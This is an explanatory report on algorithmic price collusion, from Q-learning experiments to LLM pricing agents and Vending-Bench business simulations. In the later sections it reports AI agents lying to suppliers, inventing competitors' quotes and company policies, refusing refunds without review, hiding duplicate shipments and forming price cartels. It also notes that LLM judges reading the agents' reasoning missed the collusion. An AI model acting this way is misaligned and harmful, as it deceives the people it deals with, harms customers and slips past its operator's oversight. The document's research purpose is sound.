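The averages combine very different outcomes. The two programs settled on one identical, constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle, or both. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, argues that across the field, average prices and profits conceal how many distinct outcomes the same set-up produces.

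### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for retaliation. After the programs' strategies had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. This retaliation was fairly mild, since 1.54 is still above the competitive price. In most cases, both sellers returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

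After one program was forced to make a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period before raising them again. This is hard to explain if prices simply drift back to a resting point after a disturbance, because they should then have started rising at once. The further cut makes sense as a punishment that the program that cut first had learned to expect.

### Does the test prove collusion?

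den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that it doesn't. They reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the cartel one, so that they could check every possible strategy. A strategy then only has to state which price to charge after each of four situations, which makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs.

They give an example of two sellers that would pass the forced-cut test without colluding. Both charge the high price except after a period in which only the first seller charged the low one. If a researcher forces the first seller to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The first seller earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of the 0.337 it could have earned in each period, so the cut looks like cheating followed by punishment. But the first seller never responds to cuts by the second. The second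 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 every period, so its high price is a mistake.

The example is correct and shows a real gap in the test. It also suggests a fix, which is to force each seller in turn to cut its price. The second seller's cut would have gone unpunished, exposing the weakness.

Den Boer and colleagues also simulated the two-price market 1,000 times. In 41% of the runs, both programs learned to punish a price cut temporarily. In another 2.4%, both learned to punish a cut forever, and in 3.6% both always charged the low price. Most of the remaining runs, about 53% of the total, ended with strategies that weren't best responses to each other. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore came from programs that had failed to find the best response, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they "systematically"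 learn to collude.

Calvano and colleagues' data partly resolve this. They calculated each program's best possible response to its rival's final strategy, and in about half of the main experiment's sessions both programs were already playing it. The average profit gain in those sessions was 85%. Undercutting from such high prices raises profit at once, so staying high can be the best response only if a cut would lower later profits, which is retaliation regardless of what the forced-cut test shows. In the other half of the sessions, the programs were usually close to their best response, and the average shortfall across all sessions was around 0.2%. Tacit collusion is probably a fair description of many of these sessions, but "systematically" is probably too strong.

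A separate dispute concerns how the programs learn. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which programs learned to compete when they worked out after each period what every other price would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the difference comes from how programs explore, and that programs do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random and learn only from the price they charged. Both findings can be true, and together they mean that a technical choice an engineer might make just to speed up training can determine whether customers pay a competitive price.

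### Learning takes too long, at least in a live shop

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Amazon lets sellers' software update prices at most 30 times an hour, so 850,000 periods would take more than three years, as Hettich points out in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*. Few businesses would let a program charge partly random prices for that long.

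Den Boer and colleagues point out that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to the total it is trying to maximise. During those 165 periods, the programs choose nearly every price at random, so their earnings depend on which prices the researchers put on the list. Most of the 15 prices were above the competitive price, so two sellers choosing from the list at random would earn 0.280 on average, a profit gain of about 50% before either program has learned anything. If the list were centred on the competitive price instead, they would earn 0.172, which is less than they would earn by competing.

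This is a strong objection to the idea that a company would profit by switching on an untrained Q-learning program. It doesn't explain the prices after training, since the profit gain stayed above 60% when Calvano and colleagues extended the list of prices downwards. The 165 periods also depend on the seller being much less patient than real companies are. If a period lasts two minutes, a discount factor of 0.95 means that the seller values profit an hour from now at about a fifth of profit now. But den Boer and colleagues found that greater patience doesn't help Q-learning. As the discount factor approached 1, the share of two-price runs that ended in collusive strategies fell towards zero, and the profit gain with 15 prices also declined.

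A company could train its pricing program in a simulation beforehand. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners, without any further exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way to coordinate. It then recovered to somewhat below the old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. On Amazon's schedule, a tenth of three years is still around four months, which is slow but plausible. In financial markets, millions of periods can pass within days or hours, so slow learning is much less of an obstacle for trading programs. Language models can set prices without learning from scratch in each market.

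### Rivals that use something else

The original experiment mostly paired identical programs, which the paper lists as a limitation. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, by Den Boer and colleagues, makes this a main point. It argues that the result depends on sellers using the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and starting at the same moment. Q-learning also lost to the first alternative pricing rule they tried, so a seller would have a reason to drop it. To Den Boer and colleagues, the need for so much synchronisation suggests that sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. They think competition agencies needn't be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms yet, except where people use them to run a cartel or build them to collude.

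The point about identical programs is weaker for commercial fleets, since two shops can buy the same software from the same supplier without speaking to each other. The point about better alternatives is harder to answer, because a company that tests several pricing programs before buying one would probably notice that Q-learning does badly.

Some rivals follow a fixed rule instead of learning, and den Boer and colleagues cite work by Wang, Huang and Singh that reports collusive results in this setting too. In the two-seller market above, the outcome depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the rival always charges whatever the learner charged in the previous period. If the learner cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period, it earns 0.412, then 0.200 when it returns to the high price and the rival copies the cut. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two periods are worth 0.602, compared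 with 0.658 for staying high, so the learner's best policy is to stay close to the cartel price. If the rival always charges 1.473, the learner does best by charging 1.473 too, but it will undercut a rival that always charges 1.925 forever. A fixed rule also makes learning easier, because the learner's environment stops changing and the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy applies again.

Two fixed pricing rules can go wrong together without any learning. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) describes how this happened in 2011 with *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook on Amazon. Every day, one seller's software set its price 25% above a competitor's, while the competitor's software matched the price it saw. The price reached $23 million. A profit goal would have prevented this defect, since nobody would buy the textbook at that price.

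In Klein's simulations, the sellers take turns setting prices, which is probably more realistic than having them move at once. With only a few possible prices, the programs often settled on a collusive price and punished price cuts. With more possible prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which the price jumped and then fell in small steps as the sellers undercut each other. The average price over a cycle was still above the competitive level. Klein used Q-learning as a proof of concept and thinks companies are unlikely to rely on it alone.

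Changing costs make coordination harder. A rival that lowers its price may be cheating, or it may have found a cheaper supplier. A program that can't see the rival's costs can't tell which, so it may start a price war when the rival hasn't cheated. Ballestero's master's thesis studied this in a market where sellers take turns setting prices and their costs vary at random. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, but as the uncertainty grew, price wars became the only pattern left. Such mistakes can therefore reduce the programs' profits without making prices competitive.

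Changes in demand seem to matter less if the sellers can see them. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), both sellers got information about demand from the same outside firm. When the pricing programs were patient, they charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak, and sustained it with collusive strategies. Regulators worry about outside firms that pass on competitors' private data, but here the firm supplied information about demand, and that did not restore competition either.

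### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations that adopted the software with stations that didn't.

The researchers first had to find out which stations had adopted the pricing software, because the companies don't publish this. They searched each station's price history for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in several signs of algorithmic pricing. For example, a station might have gone from changing its price a few times a day to changing it much more often. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method mostly detected adoption.

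A simple comparison of margins (price minus cost) could still mislead. A station might buy the software because its local market is changing, and its margin would then have moved anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each petrol brand's headquarters as what economists call an instrument. A headquarters decision makes a station more likely to adopt the software but has little to do with local conditions. This works only if headquarters didn't change something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy, which is difficult to rule out.

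The working paper that Assad and the same co-authors released in 2020 gives these results:

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| No local competitor | No increase |
| At least one local competitor | Up 9% |
| Two local stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two local stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

These figures are changes in margins, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. If the margin were 10 cents a litre, for example, a 28% increase would add 2.8 cents, which most drivers wouldn't notice.

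The software did not help stations without competitors, or the first adopter in a pair. Better demand prediction should have helped both, so the gain seems to come from how the two programs respond to each other. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

That is weaker than a finding of tacit collusion. Nobody outside the companies knows what the programs optimise, whether they learn, or whether both stations in a pair bought from the same supplier. Two fixed rules that quickly match each other's prices could also raise margins, for the reason given earlier. The cause makes no difference to drivers, but it matters a lot to someone choosing an objective, because changing the reward won't fix a problem that comes from a price-matching rule.

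### What the operator can change

An operator could remove rivals' past prices from the program's memory. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, programs with no memory priced almost competitively. But Klein, citing work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, explains that a program that ignores its rivals can still overprice its product, even without any retaliation. When two sellers raise their prices together, customers can't switch to a cheaper seller, so each loses few sales. A program that doesn't take the rival into account will underestimate how much its customers care about price, and raise its price again.

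A price ceiling set in software outside the agent is cruder but more dependable. If neither seller in the two-seller market could charge more than 1.60, their profit gain could not exceed about 43%. However, a real operator doesn't know its competitive price, so it would have to base the ceiling on something it knows, such as its costs or its margins before it installed the program.

The operator can't detect the problem from profit alone, because better forecasts and softer competition both increase profit. An operator with many locations can apply the German comparison to its own margins. If margins rise by similar amounts everywhere, the program has probably become better at predicting demand. If they rise only where a nearby rival also uses pricing software, the operator should find out how the program responds when that rival cuts its price.

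## Letting language models set prices

A language model can set prices from its first day in a market, without the months of partly random pricing that make Q-learning impractical for a live shop. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

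The experiment puts language model agents into the two-seller market from the previous section, where a unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.473 and the cartel price is 1.925. In every period, each seller's agent receives a text with its goal, the unit cost and an upper limit on sensible prices. The text also contains both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus the agent's notes from the previous period. The agent writes out its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. The model has no memory between periods, so a plan can last longer than one period only if the agent writes it down. Nobody gives the agents the demand formula or tells them that their rival is also a program, and they can't exchange messages.

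### Two prompts that never mention collusion

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both make long-run profit the top priority and instruct the agent to explore many strategies. The profitability prompt also instructs the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The undercutting prompt instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the statement that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither prompt mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

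The experiment ran each prompt 21 times with GPT-4. Each run lasted 300 periods, both sellers received the same prompt, and results were averaged over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the profit gain works out at about 55%. With the profitability prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the cartel price, and profits were close to a cartel's. Changing a sentence in the prompt thus had a big effect, and an engineer might make such a change without thinking about competition law.

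Agents with the profitability prompt consistently said yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt added no new information. It seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. In 12 runs, the researchers tried another change in wording, telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory this should have lowered prices, because an impatient seller should care less about future retaliation, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

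When one seller's agent had the profitability prompt and the other's had the undercutting prompt, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. The profitability prompt therefore works well when both sellers use it, but it leaves a seller exposed to a rival with a different prompt.

The main result has held up in models newer than GPT-4. Fish and colleagues retested the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared both prompts using DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the profitability prompt, though prices were lower than in the GPT tests. About three-quarters of the runs with the profitability prompt ended above the competitive price, and the average price with the undercutting prompt was below it.

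### What the notes contain about price wars

GPT-4's plans contained 88,419 sentences, only 239 of which mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. A typical plan was to "avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war".

What a model writes may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's notes affect the price it sets. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. On average, it charged 0.039 more than it had originally. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. Both replacements erased the agent's original notes, which could have affected the price, but that can't explain why the two sentences moved the price in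 opposite directions.

The notes therefore influence prices, and fear of a price war is probably part of why prices stay high. It may be a small part, since 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices.

### Telling an agent not to collude

An obvious precaution is to add "avoid collusion" to the prompt. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this in the same market with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Each instruction had 20 runs of 300 periods, and both sellers started near the competitive price.

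| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.78 | 61% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with Wikipedia's account of how cartels work | 2.07 | 1% |

Customers paid more when the agents had orders to avoid collusion than when they had orders to collude. The orders to avoid collusion also left sellers with less profit than the plain instruction did.

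Sellers can average a price near the cartel level and still earn little profit, because very different prices can produce the same average. If both sellers always charged 1.90, their profit gain would be above 99%. Suppose instead that both charge 1.50 in half of the runs and 2.30 in the other half. At 1.50, they compete away most of their margin and earn 0.234 each per period. At 2.30, more than 60% of customers buy nothing, and the sellers earn 0.244 each. The average price is still 1.90, but the average profit is only 0.239, a profit gain of 14%.

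The real runs were probably similar to this, since the margin of error around the 1.90 implies that individual runs typically averaged about 0.4 above or below it. The instruction made a weak model erratic but didn't make the market competitive.

With GPT-5.4, the plain profit instruction led to an average price of 1.55 and a profit gain of 20%. Adding "avoid collusion" lowered the price to 1.474 and the profit gain to zero, almost exactly the competitive outcome. The paper concludes that reasoning models have a collusive bias that largely overrides the prompt, but the GPT-5.4 result is evidence against this.

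Steering, a more invasive method, did work on the small model. The researchers found the 50 moments in past runs when an agent's behavior most raised the expected profit gain, and the 50 when it most lowered it. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity while it reasoned lowered the average price to 1.49 and the profit gain to 1%. Adding it raised them to 1.77 and 78%.

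Seven language models then read the agents' reasoning and rated how likely the agents were to be colluding. Their scores didn't track the change in behavior, so an operator who reads an agent's reasoning could miss the problem. Reading it can still help, since one judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10 when the prompt openly ordered the agents to collude.

### Punishment or a misread market

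As with Q-learning, the high prices could come from tacit collusion or from agents that misread the market, for example by always charging double the cost. An operator needs to know which, because an agent that misreads its market earns less than a better agent would.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) adapted the forced-cut test from the Q-learning experiments to language models. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the models' random numbers, and in one copy they force an agent to cut its price by 10% for one period. If both sellers were charging 1.81, the cut takes one of them to 1.63, and a rival that matches it in full will also charge 1.63 in the next period. A rival that maximizes only its current profit will follow by 29% to 44% of the cut, because its own best price is lower when its competitor is cheaper, so only a stronger response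 counts as punishment.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine language models setting prices from a prompt alone that punished price cuts. It matched them in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched 37% of each cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The average price across all eight was above the cartel price, while the average profit was only 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

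Other results suggest that many of the agents were misreading the market. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten, as if the currency had changed, shouldn't affect an agent's strategy, but it changed the relative price level in six of seven set-ups. Qwen3-8B's prices, for example, went from well above the cartel price to slightly below it.

Tran and Yu also weaken one piece of evidence in the original study. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, especially with the profitability prompt, and read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only the current period, which had no reason to punish a rival. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that the original agents were punishing price cuts, though they may still have been, since Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4.

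Tran and Yu's training experiments show how little prices reveal about sellers' strategies. The experiments used reinforcement learning to train a very small model against two kinds of rival. One rival always copied the agent's last price, and the agent learned to keep its price high and ignore cuts. The other kept undercutting the agent, which learned to match the rival's price. When Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself, both pairs settled at a price of about 2.00 and earned about 50% more than the competitive profit. An auditor who saw only prices and profits couldn't have told the pairs apart. But a seller in the first pair could gain by cutting its price by 10%. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

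This matters for commercial fleets because competitors may buy the same agent. If a supplier trains an agent only to cope with a rival that undercuts it, two customers in the same town could have agents that punish each other's price cuts.

On this evidence, misreading explains many of the weaker models' high prices. It would be a mistake to rely on this explanation, because the one agent that punished price cuts was the most capable of the nine.

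### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but real competitors often use different models, data and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied these one at a time, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten runs for each combination. In the table, a patient agent is instructed to value future profit, and an impatient one to count only the current period's.

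| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and a trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| The same, with the program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
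| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five agents because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, and the table uses those figures. Five agents therefore weren't close to competing, especially since their price of 1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each run's last period. Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a three-seller cartel would, but they may have reached that price without any strategy because it is a round number and double the cost.

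Hiding prices should work because a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't notice. If a rival notices each cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' model gives the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last:

minimum δ = one-off gain from cutting / (one-off gain from cutting + ρ × loss in each later period)

In the two-seller market, the minimum is 0.39 if the rival notices every price cut and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. An agent that can't see its rival's prices may still notice its own sales falling, so ρ is rarely zero.

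Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the outcome, although the two took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one learned to follow. Q-learning programs kept changing their prices and never settled with the language model.

"Fragile" describes these results better than those from GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues tested in five runs per combination. Replacing one of two patient agents with an impatient one lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.00. This would have brought the pair much closer to a cartel's profit, so the lower price doesn't necessarily mean weaker collusion. Because 2.31 is far above the cartel price, the profit gain would be only about 14% if both sellers charged it, compared with about 96% if both charged 2.00.

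### Prompts that other models write

Companies increasingly let a language model improve their agents' prompts. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects pricing. Two seller agents shared a set of general instructions, which started out empty. After each round of simulated markets, another model read both sellers' records and notes and rewrote the instructions. Tian forbade this model from using the instructions to pass secrets between the agents.

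After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of a cartel's profit. Total profit didn't change significantly, so the optimisation mainly made existing collusion more stable and even. Under the rewritten instructions, agents were to keep a stable relative discount and avoid identical prices. These instructions had similar effects in markets not used in the optimisation.

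A supplier that sells pricing agents to two competitors could easily give both the same prompt or let one optimiser read both sets of notes. The competitors wouldn't normally do either themselves, but the supplier might see it as ordinary product improvement. An operator should therefore ask whose data its supplier uses to tune the prompt.

### What the remedies cost

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a charge for overpricing, deducted from the profit figure that the agent sees:

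reported profit = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the market price. The agents weren't given the formula linking the two, and their only evidence of it was that high prices earned less than before. The third remedy was a new seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

The table compares these with the other remedies. The last column is a rough estimate, based on the profit gain where the study reports it and on typical prices where it doesn't. Garra's rows are for the profitability prompt, with only seven runs each.

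| Remedy | Model | Price before | Price after | Change in seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid collusion" | Small DeepSeek model | 1.67 | 1.90 | −11% |
| "Avoid collusion" | GPT-5.4 | 1.55 | 1.47 | −9% |
| "Avoid collusion" | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 | 1.04 | −91% |
| Warning about monitoring | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.73 | 1.58 | −15% |
| Charge for overpricing | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.73 | 1.51 | −24% |
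| Steering | Small DeepSeek model | 1.67 | 1.49 | −18% |
| Hiding the rival's prices from one agent | DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | 1.80 | 1.58 | −24% for that agent |
| New seller with random prices | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.73 | 1.33 | −60% |

Some loss of profit is unavoidable, because the extra profit came from prices above the competitive level. GPT-5-mini lost far more than that because it priced almost at cost, which no competitive seller would do in this market. An instruction is quick to add, but its effect ranges from harmful to excellent depending on the model, so the operator should test it in a simulated market first and record profit as well as price.

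The charge for overpricing is the most promising remedy that an operator could adopt by itself. The operator can deduct the charge from the figure it gives its agent, so no money has to leave the company. The difficulty is that calculating the charge, like setting a price ceiling, requires an estimate of the competitive price. Letting another language model set the fines is easier but worked poorly. In the small DeepSeek model's market, such fines lowered the price only from 1.67 to 1.64, and with three sellers the price rose.

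Steering requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. Steering can also damage the agent's pricing. One steered Qwen model charged an average price of 1.57 and had a profit gain of zero, although two sellers steadily charging 1.57 would have a profit gain of about 34%.

Hiding a rival's prices from an agent is simple, but that agent then loses sales to a rival that still has the data. In a typical run, the informed agent charged 1.55, while the other stayed at 1.60 and earned about 11% less. Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, partly because a third seller reduces the competitive price to about 1.38 anyway. No operator would pay for an extra competitor, so only regulators or a marketplace owner could realistically use this remedy.

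## Letting an agent run a whole business

A pricing agent only sets prices, but an agent that runs a whole business also bargains with suppliers, answers complaints and makes deals with rivals. With the same profit goal, it has many more ways to make money at someone else's expense. It can do most of these by email, and an operator will find emails much harder to track than prices. In the best-documented test of such agents, they run a simulated vending machine.

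### One machine and one year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 a year, so an agent that does nothing will run out of money. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

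Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change a deal after making it. Others go out of business, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The original version had fewer of these difficulties, but Backlund and Petersson still found in 2025 that every model had runs that failed, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule. Most of the recent problems come from choices the agents make knowingly rather than from mistakes like this.

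The instructions give the agent only a profit goal, stating that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. A $2 refund lowers that balance by $2, while cheating a supplier lowers it only if the supplier finds out and stops selling.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. The agents know that their rivals are also AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The Arena instructions also include a threat of shutdown, which may affect the agents' behavior separately from the profit goal. Agents can report problems to management, but every report gets the same automatic reply and nobody intervenes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI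 Risks* (2026).

### Twenty models without rules

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models on a simulated vending business. They neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices with competitors.

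Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another charging less than the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". The agents had put their agreement in writing, which makes collusion much easier to prove if the operator keeps the emails. In the pricing experiments, researchers had to infer collusion from how sellers responded to price cuts.

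Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate and meant to raise profit. The Gazette's account describes cases without giving rates, so it is good evidence of the range of things agents will do but not of how often they do them.

Soltes and Jung charged the agents for the computation they used, on top of the $2 daily fee. The most useful finding for an operator comes from the agents' reasoning logs, which show that they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review.

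Suppose a customer asks for a $2 refund and it costs the agent 5 cents to consider the request. Paying the refund then costs $2.05, refusing it costs 5 cents, and ignoring the email costs nothing. If nobody penalises ignored emails, even a tiny charge for thinking makes ignoring them the most profitable choice. The agent then never considers the request, so it has no chance to decide that the customer is right.

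This behavior looks like an effect of the objective, since it raised the score and appeared in response to a cost the researchers added. Real companies also pay for computation, and many will want their agents to use less of it. But they can pay for complaint handling from a separate budget that doesn't count against the agent's profit.

### The same goal with different models

Andon Labs has repeated the simulation as new models came out. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models released by September and looks back at several earlier ones. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This rule separates dishonesty from weak memory fairly well.

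The balances below are averages over five or six solo runs. The conduct comes from both solo and Arena runs.

| Model | Closing balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for, didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games, paid almost no refunds |
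| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds, didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined price cartels |

All of these models had much the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain the differences in conduct. Conduct also didn't improve steadily with each release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had shown, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described another Anthropic model as a step back towards the earlier models.

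The sharpest contrast is between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The two models faced different rivals, which may explain some of the change, but a lack of opportunity is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's refusals.

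However, Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers. In one run, it worked out what it had paid, took about a fifth off, and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its old supplier's prices. An upgrade can fix one kind of misconduct without fixing another, and it can also introduce a new kind. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and an operator that tested it only for the previous model's faults would have missed this.

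Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. In a single shop, that means one agent will keep hiding them. If a fleet's agents share notes, one agent's bad decision could become the policy of every shop the company runs.

### Does misconduct pay?

The Arena games with Opus 5 give a rough estimate of how much honesty towards customers costs. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game. That $109 was 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance of roughly $7,400, and it still finished ahead of Opus 5, which had about $7,000. Paying the same amount in refunds would have cost Opus 5 only a little over $100 more a game, so the money it saved by ignoring customers made almost no difference to its result.

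GPT-6 Astra is better evidence than GPT-5.5 that an agent can do well without lying, since it had the highest balance of any model in Andon Labs' September comparison. GPT-5.5's cartels weaken its case, though it made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying refunds that Opus 4.7 refused.

But lying can still get an agent a better price in a particular deal. After its supplier refused its request for a discount, Opus 5.5 once told a competing supplier that it was already getting the discounted prices, and the new supplier matched them. An agent doesn't need to lie to make a profit, but a profit goal gives it a reason to, and nothing in the simulation reliably removes that reason.

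Later results don't support a simple trade-off between good conduct and profit, though Andon Labs subtitled its post on Opus 4.8 "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and made 17% less than Opus 5, but that gap comes from solo runs, where an agent has no rivals to form a cartel with. Measuring how much honesty reduces profit would require running the same model many times with and without a ban on lying, because different models also differ in how well they run a shop.

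Business skill probably matters much more. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep working at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the November standings. It came twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored just over $8,000 when it was new, about half the current leading balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000. If that is roughly right, the best agent makes about a quarter of what a skilled operator could earn honestly.

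The more realistic danger is that managers may choose a dishonest model because of its price and profit. A simulated year costs $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol, which lies to suppliers, and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. After those fees, Astra's lead shrinks from about $1,090 to $380. A manager who compares the two on price and profit could easily pick Sol, especially for a business with less than a year's worth of decisions to make.

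### Targets that no honest agent can reach

Vending-Bench rewards every extra dollar equally. Many real managers set a target instead, and raise it when the business meets it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested how rising targets affect agents in five kinds of economic work, including managing a portfolio, setting wages and selling on an online platform. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases, each with a rule the agent could break. The rules cover legal limits, deception, discrimination and the use of private data.

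In some cases, the user asked the agent outright to break a rule. In others, someone else in the scenario, such as a manager or a client, pushed for it. In the rest, nobody asked the agent to do anything wrong, and the only pressure came from its performance goal.

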